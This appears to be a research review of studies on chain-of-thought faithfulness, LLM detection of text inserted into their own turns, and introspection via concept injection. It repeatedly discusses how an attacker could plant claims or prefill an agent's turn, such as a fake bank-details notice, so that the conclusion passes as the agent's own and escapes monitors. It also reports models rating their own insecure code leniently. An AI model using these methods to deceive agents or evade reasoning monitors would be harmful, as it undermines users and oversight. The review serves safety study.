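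### Are hint experiments too strict?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of parameters. If a model omits the hint only because it can't include everything, it should sometimes mention the hint when given more attempts. They therefore sampled many responses and measured how often at least one out of $k$ acknowledged the hint.

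With professor hints, this figure approached 90% for one small model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose for metadata tags or visual markers. A model that acknowledges a hint 13% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. The 90% figure therefore shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone reading a single transcript still wouldn't see it mentioned in most cases.

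Their second argument is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written with a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave it to the model together with the original question, without the hint. The change in the probability of the hinted answer, $p_h$, is

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is reasoning written without the hint, and $c_h$ is reasoning written with it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the part of the hint's influence that passes through the reasoning. With professor hints, the NIE was clearly above zero for all three small models. The hint changed the reasoning, which then helped change the answer, so the reasoning wasn't just a justification for an answer the model had already fixed.

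(Their judge was poor at detecting acknowledgements, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Their comparison with other measures of faithfulness gave the same results when they kept only reasoning without any of the hint's words.)

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, makes a more practical objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that developers need the reasoning to contain enough information to monitor the model, not to record every influence. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring memory or planning.

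These replies are right that reasoning can still have value when it leaves out a hint. But they don't help much in determining where a conclusion came from, because the omitted hint is what the reader needs to know about. Accepting a planted claim also takes no memory or planning, so the model has little need to write that step down.

### Why an adopted conclusion can look like the model's own

Once a model is biased towards an answer, it can generate premises that support it. Each step may be relevant and even true, while considerations against the answer get less space or none. The result reads like an inference because much of it is one, even though its starting point came from the context.

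Models can give misleading reasoning even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes the models answered yes to both and gave an argument that looked coherent each time. At least one of those arguments had to be wrong, but a reader who saw only one might not notice.

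A reader may still find the weak step in a bad argument. R1's case for a guardian, for example, relied on doubts about the patient's mind that the question had ruled out. But finding the error doesn't show where it came from, since models also make such mistakes without a planted conclusion. And if the planted conclusion happens to be true, there may be no error to find. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models rarely notice when someone edits their reasoning. Here the model wrote all the reasoning itself, so there is no edit to detect.

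An admission is therefore much more informative than silence. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 conclusions came from planted text. At the average rate that Young found, the reasoning would admit 7 of these, leaving 3 among the 93 conclusions that seem to be the agent's own. At the rate for answers presented as the model's earlier choice, it would admit only about 4, leaving about 6 among 96. An attacker can choose the wording that leads to the fewest admissions.

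Automated readers face the same difficulty. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether models had tailored their answers to a user's preference, and its AUC was 0.71–0.73. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUC by 0.01–0.02 when the preference came from the user's message, but did not reliably improve it when the preference came from a tool.

The paying agent's step from "the details are verified" to "the payment can go ahead" would look sound in its reasoning. To catch the error, a reader would have to ask who verified the details and check the log for a phone call.

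## Whether models recognise text inserted into their own turn

An attacker who could edit the paying agent's saved conversation could insert "I phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account" into the agent's own turn, under the assistant tag, and wouldn't need to plant a notice on a web page. The agent would be much harder to deceive if it could recognise that it hadn't written the sentence. Some models recognise inserted text when asked about it, but it seems this is mostly because the text looks unusual to them.

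### Supplied words and generated words

The simplest test of this kind uses single words. Ranjan and colleagues gave six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families either a complete word pair or only its first word. The model had to copy the second word if it was given and make one up if it wasn't. It then said whether the second word came from outside or from itself. It wrote that word in its own turn in both cases, so it could answer by checking whether the word also appeared in the user's message.

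When the question came straight after the word, all six models correctly identified every word they had made up. But they were also biased towards claiming words as their own. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B claimed 52% of the words the user had supplied. Copying errors explain some of these mistakes, because a model that writes a different word from the one it received has partly made that word up.

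In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about sources. On average, they correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. This resembles the human tendency to mistake imagined words for perceived ones, but most of the effect came from the models switching to "supplied" as their default answer. They gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own.

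A measure called $d'$ separates the ability to tell two sources apart from a general preference for one answer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of its own words that a model correctly labels as its own, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it wrongly labels as its own, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that the answers contain no information about the source. Most models scored close to 0 in the delayed test, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A model that favours neither answer would score 2.0 by labelling about 84% of each kind of word correctly.

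In another condition, the models received feedback after each answer on whether it was correct. On average, this only changed which answer they preferred, and balanced accuracy stayed at about 57%. Accuracy on their own words rose a lot, to 56.7%, while accuracy on supplied words was 56.5%. Llama 3.3 70B got slightly better in the shorter runs, while Gemma 3 12B started getting the sources backwards. After the delay, the models' confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers, so it didn't help distinguish them.

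Most of these models apparently failed to look up something that was still in front of them. (The researchers left the context length at their software's default, so if a run exceeded it, the model would have lost the earliest pairs.)

### Noticing inserted text and resisting it

A model can't look up who wrote text inserted into its own turn, because no other copy of the text shows who wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such insertions anyway in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They avoided harmful text, because a model may refuse to continue it even if it doesn't recognise that someone else wrote it. They used 1,527 trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions where it chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

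They then inserted one of three things into the model's turn:

- the beginning of a chain of thought, cut off in mid-sentence
- the first 25 or so words of an answer
- a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

The text argued for or against the model's usual choice. For the main results, the tested model had written the text in a separate conversation, after being told to argue for a particular side.

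The researchers scored detection and resistance. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. To measure resistance, a judge checked whether the model's final choice differed from the one the inserted text favoured, regardless of who the model said wrote that text.

Of the eight models, only three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash detected insertions more often than chance. Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on inserted reasoning that opposed its preference. Because it never labelled its own text as inserted, this score means it detected about 35% of the insertions. It also detected about 35% of inserted openings, but only 9% of inserted earlier answers. It resisted the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases, more often than it detected the insertion.

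Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all models and conditions, with a correlation of 0.08. With inserted openings, Opus followed the text but said it wasn't its own in 28% of cases, and resisted the text without noticing the insertion in 12%. With inserted earlier answers, these figures were 4% and 28%. The model has to finish the sentence that an inserted opening begins, but it can start afresh when asked for its final choice after an inserted answer.

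The two scores also depend on different features of the text. Wang and colleagues compared text that argued for the model's preference with text that argued against it, and text in the model's own wording with versions that another model had rephrased. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of detection and resistance, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 4.7 would raise a 20% chance to 54%.

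| Model | Detection, if text opposes preference | Detection, if another model rephrased it | Resistance, if text opposes preference | Resistance, if another model rephrased it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 0.6 |

The Claude models therefore detected wording unlike their own and resisted opinions they didn't share. A model that reliably prefers indie games will tend to return to them even if it doesn't detect the inserted text. Opus also resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, but it didn't detect insertions more often on those questions.

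Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers mentioned possible tampering only after the model had finished writing. Warning Opus at the start raised detection by 24–28 percentage points and resistance by 17–45. However, the warning also made Opus more likely to abandon its own position when the earlier answer had not been tampered with, from 1% of cases to 12%.

Detection matters more for a planted account number, because the agent has no preference to drift back to.

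### What gives inserted text away

The Claude models detected inserted reasoning much less often when it imitated their style. Wang and colleagues again had each model write the text to insert, but first showed it five of its own genuine answers to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 34% to 6%, and it detected no inserted openings or earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. A model that remembered what it had written should have detected the text equally well with or without the imitation, because it had written both versions outside the current conversation.

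Models that seemed unable to detect inserted text sometimes detected it when its style was absurd enough. Gemma 3 27B disowned 96% of its turns when they contained internet baby talk, but only 1% when they were in capitals with rows of exclamation marks. DeepSeek V3 accepted as its own all the text in capitals, all the text in pirate dialect and most of the baby talk.

Asking the question differently can raise the scores a lot. Opus's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when the model could think before answering, and to 86% when it was told how such an insertion works and what to look for. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention tampering.

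Opus's stated reasons for its verdicts make the 96% less impressive. When it flagged inserted reasoning, 97% of the time it cited an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes in reply to a casual question. The researchers had to use a visible tag because Anthropic doesn't let outsiders write into Claude's hidden reasoning. For inserted openings, Opus mostly cited the wording or a claim to have tastes and sensations that it doesn't have. For earlier answers, it cited the wording and, half the time, a contradiction with what it said next. These reasons agree well with the effects of rephrasing and imitation, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

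Longer and more realistic transcripts contain even more clues unrelated to authorship. When Wang and colleagues showed models records of software agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record as their own if the agent had succeeded. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything when the question was about coding, including most of its own successes, so it would have received an excellent score on a test that used only other models' work.

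The testing software can also reveal which messages were inserted. When it reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added tags that the transcript viewer didn't show. The tags were included in Opus 4.5's input, and the model sometimes cited them as proof that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed its results on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

Such clues may explain why no model did well on every kind of transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding records and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the newest models in the study, so later models may well do better.

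In another experiment, the researchers took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source, and asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had replaced it. None of the models had taken part in the original conversations, so they couldn't rely on memory of authorship, which makes the experiment a useful comparison. Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more likely to have been replaced than an original one about 80% of the time, purely by noticing that the turn didn't match the others. Some older models did worse than chance.

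When asked only to continue these conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced an answer with an irrelevant one about a software library. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it proceeded as if the irrelevant answer weren't there.

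### Edited chains of thought

Napa and colleagues tested whether four open-weight reasoning models notice changes to their chains of thought on difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They left half the chains unchanged, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the rest, they added an irrelevant step, deleted the second half, paraphrased the text, or replaced the whole chain with another model's reasoning about the same problem.

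The models did no better than chance unless the instructions mentioned that someone might have edited their reasoning. Even with this warning, they usually did only slightly better than chance, and the difference could often have been luck. On the science and general knowledge questions, they tended not to notice when half of their reasoning was deleted. They did no better when asked to point out changes while still reasoning, which is when noticing them would be most useful.

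Napa and colleagues then repeated the test with chains that other models had written. If a model could recognise its own reasoning, it should have detected edits to its own chains more easily. On the general knowledge questions, none of the four models showed a significant difference, and two did slightly better on the other models' chains.

When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it in 42.5–89.5% of the general knowledge questions, depending on the model, but they almost never found a deleted or paraphrased step. In a related test, the researchers inserted an on-topic step that didn't follow from the previous one, and detection fell well below chance. A planted conclusion would normally be on topic, so these models do worst in the realistic case.

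These results may not apply to the best proprietary models, whose developers don't let outsiders edit their reasoning. But they are consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that open-weight models hardly ever noticed insertions unless the style was bizarre.

### Disowning harmful text

Models disown inserted text more readily when it breaks their rules. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave ten open-weight models 1,085 harmful requests, forced each reply to begin as if the model had agreed to help, and let the model write the rest. They then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the forced opening had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed on average to have meant 25.3% of the replies.

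This figure means little without a comparison, since some models claim everything they are asked about and others claim very little. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtracted it from the rate for replies without a forced opening:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{ordinary reply}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{forced opening})$$

Qwen3-14B showed the largest difference, 74 percentage points. It claimed about 87% of its ordinary replies as its own, and 13% of the forced replies. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little difference, or claimed the forced replies more often.

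Two results are evidence against Qwen3-14B's apparent ability to recognise text inserted into its replies. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models nearly always answered no, whether or not the reply had a forced opening. When the forced opening was harmless text unrelated to the request, the difference between replies with and without one almost disappeared for the Qwen models. They were apparently disowning text because it was harmful rather than because it was inserted. Two Gemma models did react to the harmless openings, perhaps because these didn't fit the question.

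The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Llama models mostly said that the reply violated their policies, and Gemma models mostly said that their safety protocols had failed. Nguyen and colleagues also removed an activation direction that models use to refuse harmful requests, which reduced the difference to less than 6 points on all six models they tested. Removing random directions also reduced the difference on the four smaller models, so refusal is probably not the only mechanism.

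(The question about intention is also a little unfair. The model did write most of the harmful reply, even though somebody else wrote the beginning.)

A model can object to inserted text instead of suspecting that someone inserted it. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test with questions about ethics and about the model's own goals, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of inserted reasoning, up from 49%. But its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance, and it tended to treat the text as its own mistake. For example, after an inserted answer said it was immoral to wake a niece for school, Opus reversed the verdict and apologised for "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

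### Going easy on one's own work

Models may also review text more leniently when it appears in their own turn. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. They showed the same action either in a user's message or in the model's own turn, so any difference in the rating had to come from the presentation.

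When its own code was presented in a user's message, GPT-5 ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in its previous turn and to 89% when it rated the patch in the same turn in which it wrote it. It rated patches in its own turns more leniently, especially failing ones. In one experiment, models that had written insecure code because of a prompt injection were five times as likely to approve it when it appeared as their own work. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

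Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually written the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it ranked them correctly 99% of the time even when they appeared in its own turn. So the models must respond in some way to their own writing, although nobody asked them who wrote it.

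An attacker might therefore benefit less from the bias than expected, because a model may be less lenient towards a planted sentence whose style differs from its own. But in a set of risky computer tasks, some models were also lenient towards actions they hadn't taken. And the paying agent itself wrote "I verified the new details" after reading the notice, so the bias will probably help the attacker if the agent reviews that sentence in the same conversation.

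### Memory of authorship or detection of unusual text

Models often fail when asked directly whether they wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below 90%, the accuracy they would have reached by always answering no. They rarely answered yes, and did little better than chance at naming which of ten models had written a text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, earlier studies had mixed results, and in one of them the models picked whichever answer they judged best.

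Their predictions contain more information than these answers do. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next token while they read different texts, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, and rises as it spreads its bets. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each read all the answers as if they were its own turn. Every model was more certain while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a raw model that had not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant.

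This is a form of self-recognition that doesn't require memory. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, so little of it is surprising to the model. G. and Lindsey found that the activations of Llama 3.1 70B track how surprising each incoming token is, and that pushing these activations towards "surprising" made the model's predictions of what comes next less certain. The model may simply be detecting whether a text matches what it would have predicted.

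Their second experiment is closer to a test of memory. They asked Llama to "think of a food" and forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model usually reported that someone had inserted this opening. The researchers then replaced the vectors stored for the user's question with those from a prompt that asked about haggis, and left the vectors for the answer unchanged. Reports of an insertion almost disappeared for four of the five topics tested and became much rarer for the fifth. The reverse edit made the model say that unforced answers were not its own.

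G. and Lindsey conclude that the model commits to a topic while reading the question, stores this intention, and later compares its answer with it. Editing only the part of the activations that tracks surprise left the model's reports unchanged, so the comparison doesn't depend on that signal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment in which altering a model's activations made it accept a prefill.

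One weakness of the haggis experiment is that the replaced vectors contain the question as well as any intention. When these come from a prompt about haggis, an answer about pizza no longer fits the question, and the model might disown it for that reason alone. This mismatch can't explain why the model disowned haggis in the first place, since haggis is a valid answer to "think of a food", but the model might have done so only because haggis is an unlikely choice. A better test would keep the question's meaning fixed and change only the food the model was about to name. The experiment also used one model and very simple prompts, without the long tool results that an agent has to read.

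On balance, the evidence favours the view that a model detects inserted text because it is unlike what that particular model would write. This explains why the Claude models miss inserted text that imitates their own writing, and why a model can spot a replaced turn in a conversation it never took part in. A stored intention may also help, at least for short answers.

Even an agent that recognised its own writing perfectly would detect only inserted sentences, such as "I phoned the supplier". It would correctly identify "I verified the new details" as its own, because it did write that sentence.

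## Whether models can report their internal states

Even if the agent recognised "I verified the new details" as its own sentence, it would need some access to the processing behind the sentence to work out why it wrote it. Models answer questions about their own processing fluently, but they may only be imitating how people in their training data talk about themselves, and researchers usually have nothing to check the answers against. Concept injection provides a check. Researchers add a known concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Some models sometimes notice the concept and name it correctly, but they are much worse at telling how it got there.

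### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average for 100 other words leaves roughly what is specific to bread:

$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b \in B} h(b), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, v_c$$

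Here $h(c)$ is the recorded activation for the concept $c$, and $B$ is the set of other words. The second formula describes the injection, which adds the vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h_t$ at every token from just before the question to the end of the model's reply.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. They then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported detecting an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread even if it doesn't detect the injection, and it could then infer the injection from its own output.

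Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models reported one. A "yes" was therefore informative, but a "no" was very weak evidence that nothing had been injected. For example, when the vector for "ocean" was injected, the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept. The explanation in the prompt also helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

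Another experiment tested whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they are reading. Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word to the tokens of a sentence. He then asked the model in one prompt what word it thought about while reading the sentence, and in another to repeat the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. But each prompt specified whether to report the thought or the text, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can tell for itself which of the two a word came from.

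### Getting a model to accept a word it didn't choose

Lindsey also used concept injection to study how models recognise a prefill. The model read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had said it on purpose or by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

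In other trials, Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the tokens of the sentence, before the forced answer. The model then accepted the word as intended more often and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey compared this with trials without an injection and trials with the vector for some other word, across 50 pairs of sentences and words, and found that the effect depended on the injected concept matching the forced word. Adding the vector after the forced answer, on the tokens of the question about intention, did not have a similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many other models.

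The sentence was the same in all the trials, so the model's changing verdict on the forced word can't be explained only by it rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said. The model must also have used activations stored before the answer. Lindsey interprets these as a record of what the model intended to say. But as in the haggis experiment, the edit may have made the word fit what the model had read, even without a stored intention. The model could still repeat the sentence, but the edit may have changed how it understood it.

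On either reading, the model checks whether a word fits its earlier activations, so somebody who can change those activations can make the model report that it intended a word when it didn't. This worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model, and the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Models therefore probably don't have one general ability to inspect themselves that serves both tasks.

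### Are models just more likely to say "yes"?

An injection might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question is. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that this fully explained the apparent detections by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. After a correction for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect the strongest early-layer injections with 97.3% accuracy. The researchers then made the same injections while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

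Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but these were easy factual questions, which may be too different from the one about injected thoughts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and asked Qwen questions closer to the original one. For injections at many layers, Qwen reported an injected thought in another model about as often as in itself. At one of the better layers, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often than either of these.

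Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the objection differently, on Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and tested both the resulting vector and its opposite. If detection depended on a push along a single "yes" direction, the two could not both trigger it. Both did for 23.3% of the pairs of concepts that the model detected well. A general shift towards "yes" is therefore enough to explain the small Llama model's results and probably inflates the results for larger models, but it doesn't account for all of them.

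Hahami and colleagues also asked questions where a shift towards answering "yes" wouldn't help the model. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when they made the injections after the first several layers.

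These tasks may need very little self-knowledge, though. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B a similar test with nine sentences. The model found the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, and a simple linear probe found it 99.1% of the time. When the network was untrained and its weights were still random, the probe found it 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. A strong injection therefore leaves a trace that a probe can detect even in an untrained network, and a model can report such a trace without any wider access to its own reasoning. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that in some models the ability to locate an injection depends on very few components. On the test set where models did best, removing ten components reduced Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 84% to 14%, but Llama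 3.1 8B's only from 69% to 55%.

### Signals that the answer denies

A model can also be more capable than its answers suggest. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only through the key-value cache from that exchange. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

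The researchers then used the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at a middle layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had stopped there. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near the end of the network, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. However, the same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's failure to report an injection can therefore depend on the prompt, and a prompt that helps one model can hurt another.

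Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that could explain such denials. They studied features, patterns of activity inside the network that often correspond to recognisable content. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No" and is most active when there is no injection. A much larger group, the evidence carriers, responds to injected vectors. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others to general signs of surprise in a text. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, and when they suppress them enough, the model stops giving its default "No".

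The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Resetting the strongest gates to the values they have without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model report an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the influence of the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

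The default "No" seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The raw version of Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B began to distinguish the two cases only after preference training. The OLMo model that Rubin and colleagues tested could locate an altered sentence without this training, so that task is evidently different. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it too quick to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Fine-tuning can also improve detection.

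### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual but have no direct knowledge of what it is. They injected 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4–54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1–14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". Partial access to the injected concept should have produced wrong answers related to the right one.

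The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model reported an injection nearly as often, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. A model may therefore notice an anomaly first and name the concept later because the vector keeps making the relevant words more likely. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detecting a concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of Gemma.

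Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have partial evidence against this view. After removing the vector, they gave their model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. With the most favourable prompt, the predictions near the end of the network contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept; perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. The model nearly always identified "programming" when it was injected, but never "cats" or "bread". Since the answer was a number, a tendency to write words related to the concept can't explain the correct answers. But a lingering trace of the injected concept could make its list entry seem more fitting without the model recognising that anyone had injected it, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge.

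### Mistaking a prompt for an injected thought

The most relevant objection for planted conclusions is that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting any oddity, without identifying its source, because its state was unusual only when there was an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the oddity came from the text. They wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it, and they did not alter its activations.

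When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injected thoughts, which could be reasonable given the missing option. When the researchers added the option that someone had manipulated the text, the models still couldn't separate the two cases, even though the text responsible was in the prompt. Llama mostly chose an injection into its activations, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

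Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack introspection altogether, and they couldn't test the Claude models because outsiders can't access the activations. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar weakness. In some prompts, they falsely told the model that the researcher had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. With the explanatory document, balanced accuracy was 84% under this false description and 70% under the true one. The model apparently detected that something had made a concept prominent and agreed with whatever cause it was given.

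Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that comes close to asking models to report which source they used. In that study, models read a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and learned from examples to predict whether their stored knowledge or the context had more influence on their internal processing. Classifiers that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well, so the models' success is weaker evidence of introspection than it seemed. Some facts are probably better known than others, and a model could use that to guess which source will have more influence without observing which one did.

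### Seen or thought?

Models that process images can be given a task much like human reality monitoring. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave six such models an image and sometimes injected a concept while the model wrote its answer. The model had to state the main object it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. The researchers told the model in the prompt that an injected thought was separate from the image.

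In 34.7% of trials with a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B reported the injection and named the concept without claiming to see it. It gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. When the researchers made the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept 3.3% of the time, so the question about injected thoughts clearly helped. None of the other models showed this advantage, although one couldn't follow the comparison prompt.

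When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma's rate of correctly reporting the injected concept fell to 2.7%, and its rate of reporting any injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. Stronger injections didn't help Gemma identify the source either. With the grey image, it claimed to see the injected concept in 0% of trials at the weakest setting, 23% at the middle one and 51% at a stronger one. Ordinary steering may explain part of this increase, because a strong vector makes its word more likely at the first place in the answer form where a word fits, and the question about the image came first.

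That explanation doesn't work for a further experiment, in which the researchers added concept vectors, built from pictures instead of words, only to the tokens that represent the image. Gemma claimed to see the concept in 47–49% of trials and reported an injected thought in at most 2%. When the researchers added random vectors to the same tokens, Gemma reported an injection up to 46% of the time. So Gemma could detect meaningless changes to the image tokens, but it treated an added concept as part of the image. When asked to describe real photographs, it mentioned the added object, which wasn't in the photograph, in 87% of captions.

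Small changes to the prompt also changed the reported source. Removing the sentence that separates thoughts from the image lowered correct reports from 34.7% to 10.0% and raised reports of seeing the concept from 23% to 65%. Asking about the injection before the image reduced correct reports to zero. The model still had the information in that case, because adding a direction that favours "yes" raised correct reports to 38.7%. Under another prompt, the same direction produced more "yes" answers but hardly any correct names, and Gemma still reported seeing the concept about half the time. A wrong source report can therefore come from failing to report an injection or from mistaking where the content belongs.

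With another wording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, even though nothing had been injected. When shown an apple, for example, it gave "temptation" as the thought. It had presumably made that association itself but attributed it to the experimenter.

### From altered activations to planted text

An injected vector puts the model in a state that the text alone would not have produced, so there is a mismatch to detect. Reading the notice about the bank details produces the activations that such a notice normally produces, so a mechanism that detects mismatches would not react to it. The 20% detection rate therefore gives almost no information about how often a model would notice a planted claim. If anything, Gemma's reports about images suggest that models will treat content as genuine if it arrives in the usual place and makes sense there.

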